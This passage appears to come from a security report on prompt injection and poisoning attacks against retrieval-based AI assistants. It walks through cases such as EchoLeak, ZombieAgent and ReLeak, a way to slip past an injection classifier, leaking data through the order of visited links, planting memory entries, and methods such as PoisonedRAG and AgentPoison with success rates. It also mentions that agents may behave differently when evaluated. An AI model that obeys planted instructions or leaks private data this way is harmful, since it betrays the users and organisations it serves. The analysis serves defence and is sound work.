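| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Email | Mail, files, Teams chats and other material in Copilot's input | An image that the browser fetched through a trusted Microsoft address | Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | Email with hidden text | The connected mailbox | A web request from OpenAI's servers | OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses |
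| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Email or shared file | Connected accounts, chat history and memories | Requests to addresses that the attacker had prepared | OpenAI restricted links from emails in December 2025 |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Calendar invitation | The user's private meetings | A new calendar entry that the attacker could read | Google added protections |
| Rovo (Atlassian) | Uploaded file, support ticket or other outside text | Work tickets, internal documents and connected services | A web request | None when PromptArmor published, over two months after its report |
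| ReLeak (Copilot) | Email | Mail, documents and other data that the employee may open | Images, generated documents or a code sandbox | Microsoft issued three patches between September and November 2026 |

The two Copilot cases show that attackers had to change little over 18 months. Before EchoLeak, Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but Ravia's team got past it by writing the email as if to its human recipient and never mentioning AI. They also made the email long and covered many office topics in it, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. In the ReLeak tests, Copilot refused a direct order but obeyed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to Cato's report as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

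The routes by which data can leave are a harder problem for supporters of containment, because several of them didn't look like routes out. Gemini wrote to a calendar. EchoLeak used an address that Microsoft's software had approved. In one ReLeak attack, Copilot saved a document containing a link, and a Microsoft background service later visited the link. An administrator who switched off Rovo's web search might have thought that data could no longer leave that way, but PromptArmor found that Rovo kept the tool for opening web pages.

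A limit written in code protects a company only if the code covers every route. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that Microsoft's documentation said Copilot's code sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, yet the researchers sent data out of it. Customers can't always correct such mistakes. As far as Ravia's team knew, administrators had no setting that would have prevented EchoLeak.

Other researchers found more flaws in Copilot in 2026, though not all of them began with retrieved text. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, which required the victim to click a prepared link. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, which used malicious links and planted entries in Copilot's memory.

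All six cases in the table were researchers' demonstrations. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knew of none affected by ReLeak. In eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, a Radware executive said that attackers were already exploiting companies' limited ability to see what their agents do, but gave no example. The phishing emails that Barracuda found are evidence only of attempted attacks.

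One company has used prompt injection outside a test. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said this was part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop.

The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because ShadowLeak left no trace on the customer's network and a Rovo user who reopened the chat saw an ordinary answer. On the other hand, security firms publish the attacks that work and often sell protection against them, so a list of successes can't show how often an attack would succeed. The published attacks are better evidence about the cause, since different companies built the products and each attack combined outside text, private data, and a way to send that data out.

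### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

Radware told OpenAI about ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. In its simplest form, the attack worked about half the time, and it worked considerably more often when Radware added urgency and a more official-looking web address. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August. After the patch, ChatGPT could open a web address only in the exact form it had received, so it could no longer add stolen details to the address.

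Radware published its account of ShadowLeak on 18 September and reported ZombieAgent eight days later. This time the attacker supplied many complete addresses in advance, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data. ChatGPT never altered an address, so the new restriction had no effect. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the fix stopped the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions.

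The earlier patch failed because it controlled what an address could contain, but an agent can also leak information through its choice of address. An agent that chooses one of *N* addresses can convey up to log₂ *N* bits per visit to someone who watches all of them. With 32 addresses, each visit can carry 5 bits, so 16 visits can carry 80 bits, enough for a strong random password. To close this route completely, the software has to stop an agent that has read both an attacker's text and private data from making any request the attacker can observe. Willison's rule would do that without anyone having to foresee how the data might be encoded.

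ZombieAgent also got around a restriction on memory. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used connected services such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and connected services afterwards. A malicious file could write rules into ChatGPT's memory, and in later chats ChatGPT read those rules, opened the mailbox and carried out the attacker's task before answering the user.

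Any rule that applies to one session at a time has a weakness, because stored notes outlast the session. In the two-flag design, the program would have to save the flags with the notes and restore them when the agent reads the notes again.

The lesson did not spread to other companies either. In 2025, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening addresses that it had composed itself, but Rovo would still do so when PromptArmor reported the Rovo flaw in May 2026. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* predicts that the cycle of patches and new attacks will continue indefinitely.

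Radware needed only a modest change to revive ShadowLeak, and customers could not have known during those 81 days that the route was open. These facts weaken the case for layered safeguards, though supporters can answer that OpenAI closed both routes before anyone is known to have lost data, and that each patch makes the next attack harder.

### What containment costs

Many people want assistants because they can do all three things. Ori Lahav, a researcher at the security firm Rubrik, points out that the conditions that create the risk also make AI useful. He made this point while presenting ChatMate, another attack on Copilot, described in a Japanese report carried by HeadTopics (2026). A document with hidden instructions led Copilot to break out of its code sandbox and open a two-way connection to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026.

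Evoke Security (2025), another security firm, objects that Meta's rule either limits what an agent can do or shifts the burden to users by asking for their approval, a safeguard it says is known to fail. Meta admits that the rule won't suit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, doubts that companies can keep private data away from agents. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares the effort to Whac-a-Mole, because agents work on users' computers and find data that nobody deliberately gave them. He would assume that agents will find private data, and concentrate on detecting misuse and reacting quickly. His company sells AI security, but David C also recommends keeping detailed logs,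 since an attacker will probably need several attempts and failed tool calls may reveal the attack. Detection helps less against an attacker who has already practised on their own account.

Supporters of containment can reply that few tasks need all three abilities at once. An assistant can look up payment terms without being able to send email, and it can research a new supplier on the web without access to existing contracts. A company can run these tasks in separate sessions and require approval only for work that needs all three abilities. Suppose the assistant drafts 50 emails a day, and only five come from sessions that have read both outside text and private data. Software can send the other 45 automatically, and an employee can read the remaining five carefully.

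How much this rule helps depends on the work. If a purchasing department uses an agent to answer suppliers, and the agent can see confidential prices, staff would still have to approve nearly every reply. The rule would effectively ban an agent from doing the same job overnight without supervision. Meta hopes that other AI agents could eventually take over the approvals, but an outsider might be able to mislead those agents too.

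## The case for leaving retrieval out until defences mature

Containment works only if programmers find every route by which an agent can do harm, and in ChatGPT, Rovo and Copilot they missed some. More cautious people conclude that an organisation should keep its documents away from agents until somebody has shown that the protections hold. They argue that waiting is worth some lost convenience because a company can't undo a leak of its contracts.

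Leaving retrieval out can mean using none, using no live or outside sources, or keeping no persistent index. Nearly all the evidence from practice concerns partial restrictions. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cline each restrict retrieval in some product, but all of those products still search something. Anthropic and Cline chose not to use an index largely because they expected better answers without one, though security was a further reason.

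### No retrieval, no outside sources, no index

Without retrieval, the model receives only the employee's question and whatever the employee pastes in. The supplier's email with the hidden instruction may still reach the mailbox, but no program copies it into the model's input. The agent has no corpus, so the first of the four factors in a successful attack is zero. A thief has no document store to query, and a payroll folder that someone left open by mistake is no easier to find than before. An employee who pastes the supplier's email into the chat may still copy the hidden instruction into the model's input.

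A company can exclude only live and outside sources, letting the assistant search approved manuals and signed contracts but not mail, support tickets or web pages. Far fewer people can then write to the corpus. Excluding the live web also closes one route by which data can leave.

An agent without a persistent index opens the original files whenever it needs them. An outsider can still plant text in those files, but the company has no second copy of its sensitive text to protect. This approach also avoids errors caused by outdated copies of permissions. If an indexing program copies a contract's permissions on Monday and the legal department tightens them on Tuesday, then until the next update an assistant using the index may show the contract to someone who can no longer open it. An agent that opens the file with the employee's own credentials is subject to the current permissions, including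 any mistakes in them.

To search material on other people's servers, a company usually has to either contact those servers live or keep a stored copy. The choice depends on whether it worries more about data leaving through the live requests or about an attacker getting into the stored copy.

### The cost of changing course

A company can add retrieval at any time, but removing it is harder. Administrators have to find and delete the index, the saved conversations and the agent's notes, and staff may have forgotten how they used to find information.

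The invented figures from the case for layered safeguards show when this matters. The assistant was worth £300,000 a year after the cost of safeguards, and a successful attack would cost £5 million. Suppose the company thinks the yearly chance of a successful attack is either 2% or 8%, with equal odds, and expects a year of published tests to settle which. At 2%, it gains £200,000 a year on average from the assistant. At 8%, it loses £100,000 a year. If it waits a year and then connects only if the chance turns out to be 2%, its average gain over five years is

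$$V_{\text{wait}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4\times £200{,}000=£400{,}000$$

If it connects at once, it gains £50,000 on average in the first year. Should the chance then turn out to be 8%, the company disconnects at a cost of *D*:

$$V_{\text{now}}=£50{,}000+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4\times £200{,}000-\tfrac{1}{2}D=£450{,}000-\tfrac{1}{2}D$$

Waiting is better if disconnecting would cost more than £100,000. A trial with ten users would probably cost less than that to end, so the argument favours a small trial over waiting. If a company's whole purchasing department would come to depend on the assistant, the argument favours waiting. The calculation assumes that the company learns something during the year. If it learned nothing, it would do better on these figures to connect at once, because the average yearly gain is positive.

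### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The strongest official support for caution comes from joint guidance by six security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. The other five agencies are the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of the other four countries, including the British centre where David C works.

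The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". For repetitive work, it suggests also considering other solutions, including ending low-value processes.

Taken literally, this advice rules out the company assistant, which reads confidential contracts. In a very similar case, one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action used the agent's trusted identity.

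The agencies warn that web search can carry indirect prompt injections into a model's input, and that agentic systems are an attractive target because they bring together users' prompts, secret keys and the organisational data in a RAG store. But they also recommend RAG to reduce invented answers, and nowhere advise leaving it out. A company could let an agent search its public product manuals and still follow all of this advice.

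The agencies advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks rather than wait, and to widen an agent's access step by step, with the option of going back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises the advice in the same way on its website. In July it published follow-up advice on using agents in cyber defence. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, an agent's autonomy should grow only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

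The guidance therefore supports connecting retrieval slowly for public or harmless documents, and it comes close to supporting the cautious position for confidential ones, at least for now. However, it deals mainly with agents, so it applies less to a chatbot that retrieves passages and can only answer questions.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that removes most of ChatGPT's live connections. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

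In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This should defeat even ZombieAgent's method, because the attacker would have no visits to observe.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists the other changes.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be out of date or missing |
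| Images | None from the web, and possibly none in ordinary answers |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editor | No network access |
| Files | No downloads, but users can still upload their own |
| Memory and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

OpenAI says that planted instructions can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and change how ChatGPT behaves or make its answer wrong. The setting therefore mainly limits the harmful effect, which is the last condition for a successful attack. OpenAI does not guarantee even this, and warns that data might still leave through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or techniques not yet discovered.

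Apps are the largest exception for companies. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions stay on, because some important work depends on them. OpenAI advises them not to allow apps they don't trust or actions whose effects an attacker might be able to see. In the Gemini calendar attack, for example, the assistant copied private meetings into an entry that the attacker could read.

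The same advice rates administrator-managed indexes as medium risk. Searching an existing index avoids some outgoing requests, but the index can still expose sensitive information. An organisation worried about data leaving through the network has some reason to want an index, but Cline's reasoning about stored copies is a reason not to have one.

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users. It also acknowledges that the industry has not yet fully addressed some of the risks of network features. Supporters of waiting can cite that admission, but OpenAI concludes instead that users should see a warning label and decide for themselves. On a personal account, a user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so its protection also depends on whether the user tolerates out-of-date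 search results.

### Hiding SharePoint sites from Copilot

Microsoft has gone further than OpenAI in letting customers hold back their own documents, though it did so to deal with a different problem. Many companies keep shared files on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, which divides them into sites, and over the years some sites end up open to people who shouldn't see them. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes an invented company with a budgeting site whose owner never set proper permissions because few people knew it existed. When a marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets, Copilot finds the site for him.

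Restricted SharePoint Search let administrators limit Copilot and the company's general search to a list of up to 100 sites whose permissions they had checked. Microsoft offered the setting to give them time to review permissions, and warned that Copilot would have less information and might answer less accurately.

The list did not restrict employees' use of Copilot on their own files, chats, calendars and email, or on files that they had recently opened or that colleagues had shared with them. The supplier's message in the running example would therefore have reached Copilot just as easily with the setting on. The setting protected companies from their own permission errors but did very little against indirect prompt injection.

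Microsoft is now withdrawing the setting. According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), new customers can't switch it on after 31 July 2026, and it stops working for everyone on 31 January 2027, with no extensions. Microsoft won't transfer customers' lists to another control. If a company does nothing, Copilot may begin to find content the company had held back.

Microsoft's recommended replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, reverses the default. Administrators now mark the sites that Copilot may not search, instead of naming the ones it may. A company that had approved 40 of its 300 sites would have to mark the other 260 to keep the same protection, and then mark each new sensitive site as someone creates it. If an administrator forgets a site, Copilot can search it, whereas the older setting would have kept it hidden.

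Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that the newer control affects only what people can find. Anyone who had permission to open a file can still open it, and the file stays in the search index, where the company's legal and compliance tools can reach it. Copilot can still summarise a restricted document that an employee has open in Word. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to take full effect. Microsoft cautions against overusing the control, because Copilot gives incomplete or wrong answers when it has too little content to draw on.

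At first, Copilot could still find restricted files that an employee had recently used. On 14 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was closing this gap for files that someone had viewed, edited or shared, and removing Copilot's buttons from restricted sites. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) describes the gap as a corner case and the change as unlikely to have a dramatic effect, but ranks the control among the most important for any company introducing Copilot.

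The newer control may also cost more. The older setting came with ordinary SharePoint Online plans, but moving to Restricted Content Discovery may require extra licences (Berry, 2026, *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*).

The retirement weakens the argument that a company can wait with little downside and connect whenever it chooses. A company that uses a supplier's switch to hold documents back depends on the supplier to keep offering the switch. Microsoft gave about seven months' notice, and a company that had not finished reviewing its permissions in that time would have to build new restrictions. Keeping the documents out of the connected service altogether would avoid that dependence.

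### Coding agents without an index

Anthropic and Cline left out only the stored embeddings, not all retrieval. Early versions of Claude Code had them. The tool's creator, Boris Cherny, recalled in the Latent Space podcast interview *Claude Code* that his team had indexed its code with off-the-shelf embeddings and that this worked pretty well. The team then tried several kinds of search and settled on agentic search.

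Cherny's first reason was that agentic search outperformed everything else by a wide margin. Asked for the benchmark, he said the judgement was based on "mostly vibes", along with some internal tests. His second reason was that an index goes out of date as programmers change the code. His last was security. He said that an index has to be stored somewhere, that attackers might break into its host, and that Anthropic's own code is too sensitive to upload to another company. Anthropic could host the index itself, he added, but it would still go out of date. Agentic search avoids these problems but takes longer and uses more tokens.

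Cline, whose agent also works on programmers' files, gives three reasons in a post for never building an index. Cutting code into chunks can separate a function from its definition. An index goes out of date as the code changes, so the agent may recommend functions that no longer exist. Embeddings also amount to a second version of a company's most valuable code, which Cline says doubles what the company has to protect. The doubling is a figure of speech rather than a measurement. Cline wrote the post for prospective customers and had an interest in presenting the lack of an index as a strength.

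Other accounts also suggest that quality mattered more than security. jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025) reports the views of a Cline engineer who describes himself as "actively anti-RAG". The main objection is that embedding search adds needless complexity, because code has a logical structure that an agent can follow directly. No one in these accounts attributes the decision to a theft from a code index.

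The security argument also depends on where the index is stored. In a post reproduced in *Agentic search* on Vadim's blog, Cherny wrote that the early versions kept a local database of embeddings. A thief who could read that database on a programmer's computer could probably read the code beside it, so the database would add little risk. An index on an outside company's server is riskier because that company then holds a version of the whole codebase.

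Doing without an index doesn't keep code entirely on the programmer's machine either. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* says that the tool runs locally and that nobody has to upload an index to a server. But unless the model also runs locally, the text of each file the agent opens still goes to the company that runs the model. Without a hosted index, fewer companies receive the code, and the company that runs the model receives only the files the agent opens.

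Some programmers objected that Cline had not left retrieval out. In a Hacker News discussion of its post, one commenter argued that Cline still used RAG, only without vector search and an index. Cline's Nick Baumann agreed that the agent was "still doing retrieval" but said it did so differently, by following the structure of the code from file to file.

These decisions transfer only partly to the company assistant. An agent can follow references from one code file to the next, but an email about delivery dates seldom mentions the contract that governs them. The agent would have to rely on the mail system's own search. That would avoid creating another copy of the company's mail, but the search itself normally runs on an index.

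### What would count as mature

Waiting "until defences mature" makes sense only if the people waiting can say what would lead them to stop. They can start with the gaps that the agencies identify in testing, standards and knowledge of attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that results from many current evaluations can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios, and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Agents may also behave differently when evaluated.

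A supporter of waiting could therefore ask for a guarantee that someone has tested, and not just a low attack success rate. If a system defeats *n* independent attacks in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below *p* once

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed, testers must run 2,995 independent attacks and see every one fail. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a company that received 500 attacks a year would have a 39% chance of at least one succeeding. Real attackers also adapt, so the independent attacks in the test may not represent them. A rule in ordinary code that stops an agent from sending anything outside the company needs a different test, in which testers look for routes the rule doesn't cover. Supporters of waiting can accept such a rule as mature once outsiders have searched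 hard for gaps and the designers have closed the ones found.

They would also want someone other than the seller to make the judgement. OpenAI labels certain features "Elevated Risk" and promises to remove the label once it judges that security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. Customers can't check that judgement unless OpenAI publishes its tests or lets an independent laboratory repeat them. The agencies ask developers and researchers to share evaluation findings across the field, which would give customers more evidence.

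The third gap is in standards. The agencies call the relevant standards immature, and warn that two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list of risks for language models and MITRE ATLAS, focus on weaknesses in models and may miss attacks specific to agents. A working standard would have to be specific enough for an auditor to fail a product. A requirement to use parameterised queries against SQL injection is specific enough, because a reviewer can read a program and see whether it uses them.

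One objection to waiting is that the wait may never end. David C doubts that anyone will ever rule out prompt injection in the model itself, so a company that waits for a model that never obeys a planted instruction may never use retrieval. Waiting for proof that a containment design works is more realistic, and people who would wait for that proof disagree with supporters of containment mainly about who should deploy it first. If every organisation waited, there would be no real use to learn from.

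Following the agencies' advice to test agents in isolated environments before deployment would partly avoid this problem. The company in the example could connect the assistant to a made-up mailbox and invented contracts, have its own staff plant hidden instructions among them, and see what information the assistant leaks. This trial would put no real secrets at risk, but it would reveal less about what a determined outsider could do, because an outsider might think of an attack that the staff did not.

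## How easily can an outsider get text in front of the model?

The first two conditions of a successful attack are that the attacker's text gets into the corpus (*C* in the earlier formula) and that the search returns it for a question somebody asks (*R*). If both are common in an ordinary company, the company depends on the model to ignore the text and on the software to limit what the model can do, safeguards that would seldom be needed if both were rare.

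### Who can write to each corpus

| Corpus | Who can add text | What an attacker has to get past |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | Anyone with a website, or who can edit a wiki or post a comment | The search engine's ranking |
| Inbox | Anyone who knows the address | The spam filter |
| Ticket system | Customers, and often anyone who finds the form | Usually very little |
| Shared drive | Staff, invited guests, and whoever controls one of their accounts | A login, unless an employee saves an outsider's file |
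| Agent memory | The agent's users, and indirectly the authors of whatever the agent reads | The agent's rules for what to store |

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples of people who could plant text: Wikipedia editors, owners of malicious websites, and insiders at a company with a private document store. It cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Volunteers may soon correct a false edit, but a system that copied the page in the meantime keeps the false version until its next update.

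For the company assistant, *P*(*C*) is close to 1 for an email that looks work-related and much lower for a document in the signed-contracts folder. An average over the whole corpus would mislead, because the search ranks chunks from emails and contracts together.

### How PoisonedRAG works

Zou and colleagues studied an attacker who wants a system to give a false answer to a particular question. The attacker can add a few texts to the corpus but can't read it or query the language model. In the version described here, the attacker also doesn't know which embedding model the search uses.

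Call the question $Q$, the false answer $R$, the original corpus $D$ and the set of planted texts $\Gamma$. A planted text $P$ has to satisfy two conditions. The search must place it among the $k$ texts that it returns:

$$P \in \text{Top}_k(Q;\, D \cup \Gamma)$$

It must also be persuasive enough that the model gives the false answer when $P$ is the only text it receives:

$$\text{LLM}(Q;\, \{P\}) = R$$

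In a real search, the model also receives other passages. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text which convinces the model alone is more likely to convince it in company. The attacker's overall aim is to maximise the share of $M$ target questions that end in the chosen answer:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{LLM}(Q_i;\, \text{Top}_k(Q_i;\, D\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big]$$

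The bracket counts as 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank highly but contain no false answer for the model to repeat. A convincing false account may rank too low because its wording differs from the question's. The researchers therefore had a language model write a false account of about 30 words, then put the question in front of it. The language model needed about two attempts per text.

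PoisonedRAG tested this attack on 100 questions from each of three standard collections, planting five texts per question in a system that retrieved five texts for each answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded for 97% of questions on Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million genuine texts, 99% on HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million, and 91% on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million. A large corpus offers little protection because planted texts compete only with the few genuine ones that closely match the question.

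On NQ, the repeated question and the false account each did much worse alone than together. The question alone got the text retrieved but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false account alone produced it 69% of the time; the rate fell mainly because the search returned fewer of the texts. On HotpotQA, the false account succeeded every time without the question, so attackers don't always need to do anything special to make their text rank highly.

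The planted texts also had few side effects that might have exposed them. The search returned them for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions on NQ, and they changed none of the answers.

### Filling the top five places

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant for a supplier's payment terms, and the five best genuine chunks have the similarity scores below. An attacker who has guessed the question sends five emails that repeat it and state false terms.

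| Rank | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Contract clause, 0.95 | Planted email, 0.98 |
| 2 | Contract schedule, 0.91 | Planted email, 0.97 |
| 3 | Purchase order, 0.88 | Planted email, 0.97 |
| 4 | Finance memo, 0.84 | Planted email, 0.96 |
| 5 | Old invoice, 0.80 | Planted email, 0.96 |

The contract clause is now sixth, so the model never receives it. The company's other 199,995 chunks make no difference.

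A planted chunk gets in if it scores above 0.80. All five emails would have to score above 0.95 to push out every genuine chunk, but the attack can work without that. If all five scored 0.90, the model would receive three of them along with the contract clause and schedule, giving it two conflicting accounts. Zou and colleagues found that models gave the false answer more often as planted texts took up more of the five places.

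A single email could also supply all five texts. A program that cuts documents into 100-word chunks would turn a 500-word email into five chunks, each of which could repeat the question.

Retrieving more chunks leaves room for genuine ones, but Zou and colleagues found that this only partly protects the system. When it retrieved 50 chunks and the attacker had planted five texts, the attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions, and planting more texts raised the success rate again.

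### Getting an instruction retrieved

If an employee asks about payment terms, a false statement about those terms is relevant to the question. An instruction to collect confidential figures and send them elsewhere has little in common with the question, so it scores poorly in the search. Chang and colleagues therefore had to tune malicious text before a search would return it.

The method puts a short string of about ten tokens in front of the instruction. A program generates 5,000 random strings, embeds each one together with the instruction, and keeps the 20% closest to the target question. It then makes the tokens in those strings more likely in the next batch. The full 30 rounds take 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's small model.

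With a single planted text, five to ten tokens were enough for nearly perfect retrieval on seven of the 11 test corpora. On MS MARCO and ArguAna (a collection of arguments), the researchers typically needed around 15 tokens to exceed 80% retrieval. They traced the difference to competition from genuine documents. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine text had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 when it failed.

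The attacker also needs a fair idea of which embedding model the target uses. In tests on financial questions, text tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's embeddings. Text tuned on OpenAI's embeddings transferred better, averaging 74% across the tested models. A company gains some protection by keeping its choice of embedding model private, but less if it buys a popular product whose embedding model attackers can identify.

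Simpler methods sometimes work as well. Chang and colleagues planted single emails in a real mailbox from the Enron collection and had agents answer ten common questions about it. Agents often reworded a question before searching, which should make it harder to match. But in three of the four tasks for a single GPT-4o agent, repeating the expected question in the planted email put it in the top five results every time. In the fourth task, this worked 56% of the time, and the tuned string raised the rate to 100%.

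A single GPT-4o agent retrieved the malicious email every time but ran its code in only 2% to 4% of trials, far below the rate for the group of agents that leaked SSH keys. The researchers suggest that an agent in a group runs code more readily because the code comes from another agent, and the agent running it never sees the original email.

### Planted memories and refusals

An attacker can use the same approach to plant entries in an agent's memory or to stop a system from answering. Much of the comparative evidence comes from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt 13 published attacks in one test system and ran them against the same questions.

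One of these attacks, AgentPoison, plants entries that the search returns when a user's request contains a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to predict the whole question, but does have to know the contents of the memory and how the search works, and users have to include the phrase. A retrieved entry can lead an agent to make a particular tool call.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the AgentPoison attack to make a question-answering system refuse any question containing the trigger. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on Natural Questions (NQ). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the search returned the planted text every time, but the system never refused.

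They also tested agents that store earlier requests with their solutions and retrieve similar ones to guide new tasks. AgentPoison and adapted versions of attacks such as PoisonedRAG had high success rates against these agents. A planted entry is riskier here than a false fact because the agent treats it as an example of how to do the job. Xu and colleagues group AgentPoison with two other memory attacks, MINJA and MemoryGraft, which also plant records that influence an agent's later actions.

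An attack that makes a system unusable is called denial of service. *Machine Against the RAG* introduced a version for retrieval, in which a planted document leads the system to say it can't answer. The document may contain an instruction to refuse, or text that a language model wrote to have the same effect. In the retest by Zhang and colleagues, these two methods blocked 85% and 87% of the targeted NQ questions. A third method, which tunes the document by repeated trials, blocked 59%.

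In the company example, an attacker could use such a document to hide a warning about a fraudulent supplier. An employee who gets no answer will probably look for the contract by hand, so a refusal does less harm than a plausible false answer. A refusal could do more harm in an agent that runs overnight and skips any check it finds no information for.

### Competition from correct documents

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the attacks on a medium and a large expansion of the corpus, which added more passages with correct answers. In the original NQ collection, a search usually returned only one such passage, which left four places for the attacker. The table gives attack success rates on NQ.

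| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| Refusal text written by a language model | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| AgentPoison, used to cause refusals | 99% | 5% | 3% |

The extra passages made the attacks less effective by keeping some planted texts out of the top five and giving the model correct evidence to weigh against those that got in. The CorruptRAG attack held up best. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced it for attackers who can plant only one text per question, so each text has to be as persuasive as possible.

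PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original corpus was only 62%, compared with 97% in the original study. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because they used GPT-4o-mini instead of PaLM 2, which Google has retired. Two other attacks also did much worse than in their original papers. BadRAG caused refusals for 35% of questions and Phantom for none. Published success rates depend heavily on the set-up, so a company shouldn't assume they apply to its own system.

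How much this competition helps the company depends on the question. Its holiday policy probably appears in the staff handbook, several announcements and dozens of emails, so a false version would compete with many correct ones. The payment terms for one supplier may appear only in the contract and an invoice. A false email announcing a new bank account is even harder to contradict, because older documents with the previous number are consistent with a recent change.

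*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) found the same weakness in agents that investigate software vulnerabilities. These agents search public write-ups by security researchers, and anyone can publish one. Park and colleagues wrote plausible write-ups, each with one false technical claim, such as that a nonexistent protection exists. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-documented vulnerabilities in the test, including the widely studied Log4Shell. It accepted the false claims about seven recent vulnerabilities. Those claims all concerned how software behaves when it runs, and the agent had no source code that would disprove them and no reliable knowledge from training. It rejected a claim about an eighth recent vulnerability, in the Redis database, because it had learned how the relevant part of Redis worked.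 An earlier model had accepted that claim.

Better models help when the missing evidence is general knowledge, but a model can't learn from training whether a particular supplier changed banks last Tuesday. In five challenges, Park and colleagues cut acceptance from 100% to about zero by asking the agent to separate claims it could check from those it couldn't. The agent had source code to check against in those cases. Retrieving several sources also helped, but only when a correct one existed.

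The researchers' retrieval system combined keyword and embedding search over 8,651 write-ups, and successful planted documents ranked at or near the top. This is some evidence that combining the two kinds of search doesn't keep planted documents out. However, the researchers withheld correct competing write-ups where necessary, so ranking high may have been easier than it would be on the open web.

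### More complex retrieval systems

Some systems search several times, rewrite the question, or first check whether a search is needed. Zhang and colleagues tested six such designs and found that texts written to attack a plain system often worked against them too. The attacks were much less successful against designs that search only when necessary, such as FLARE, because a planted text has no effect when the model answers without searching. This protects the company assistant very little, since it has to search to find a private contract's payment terms.

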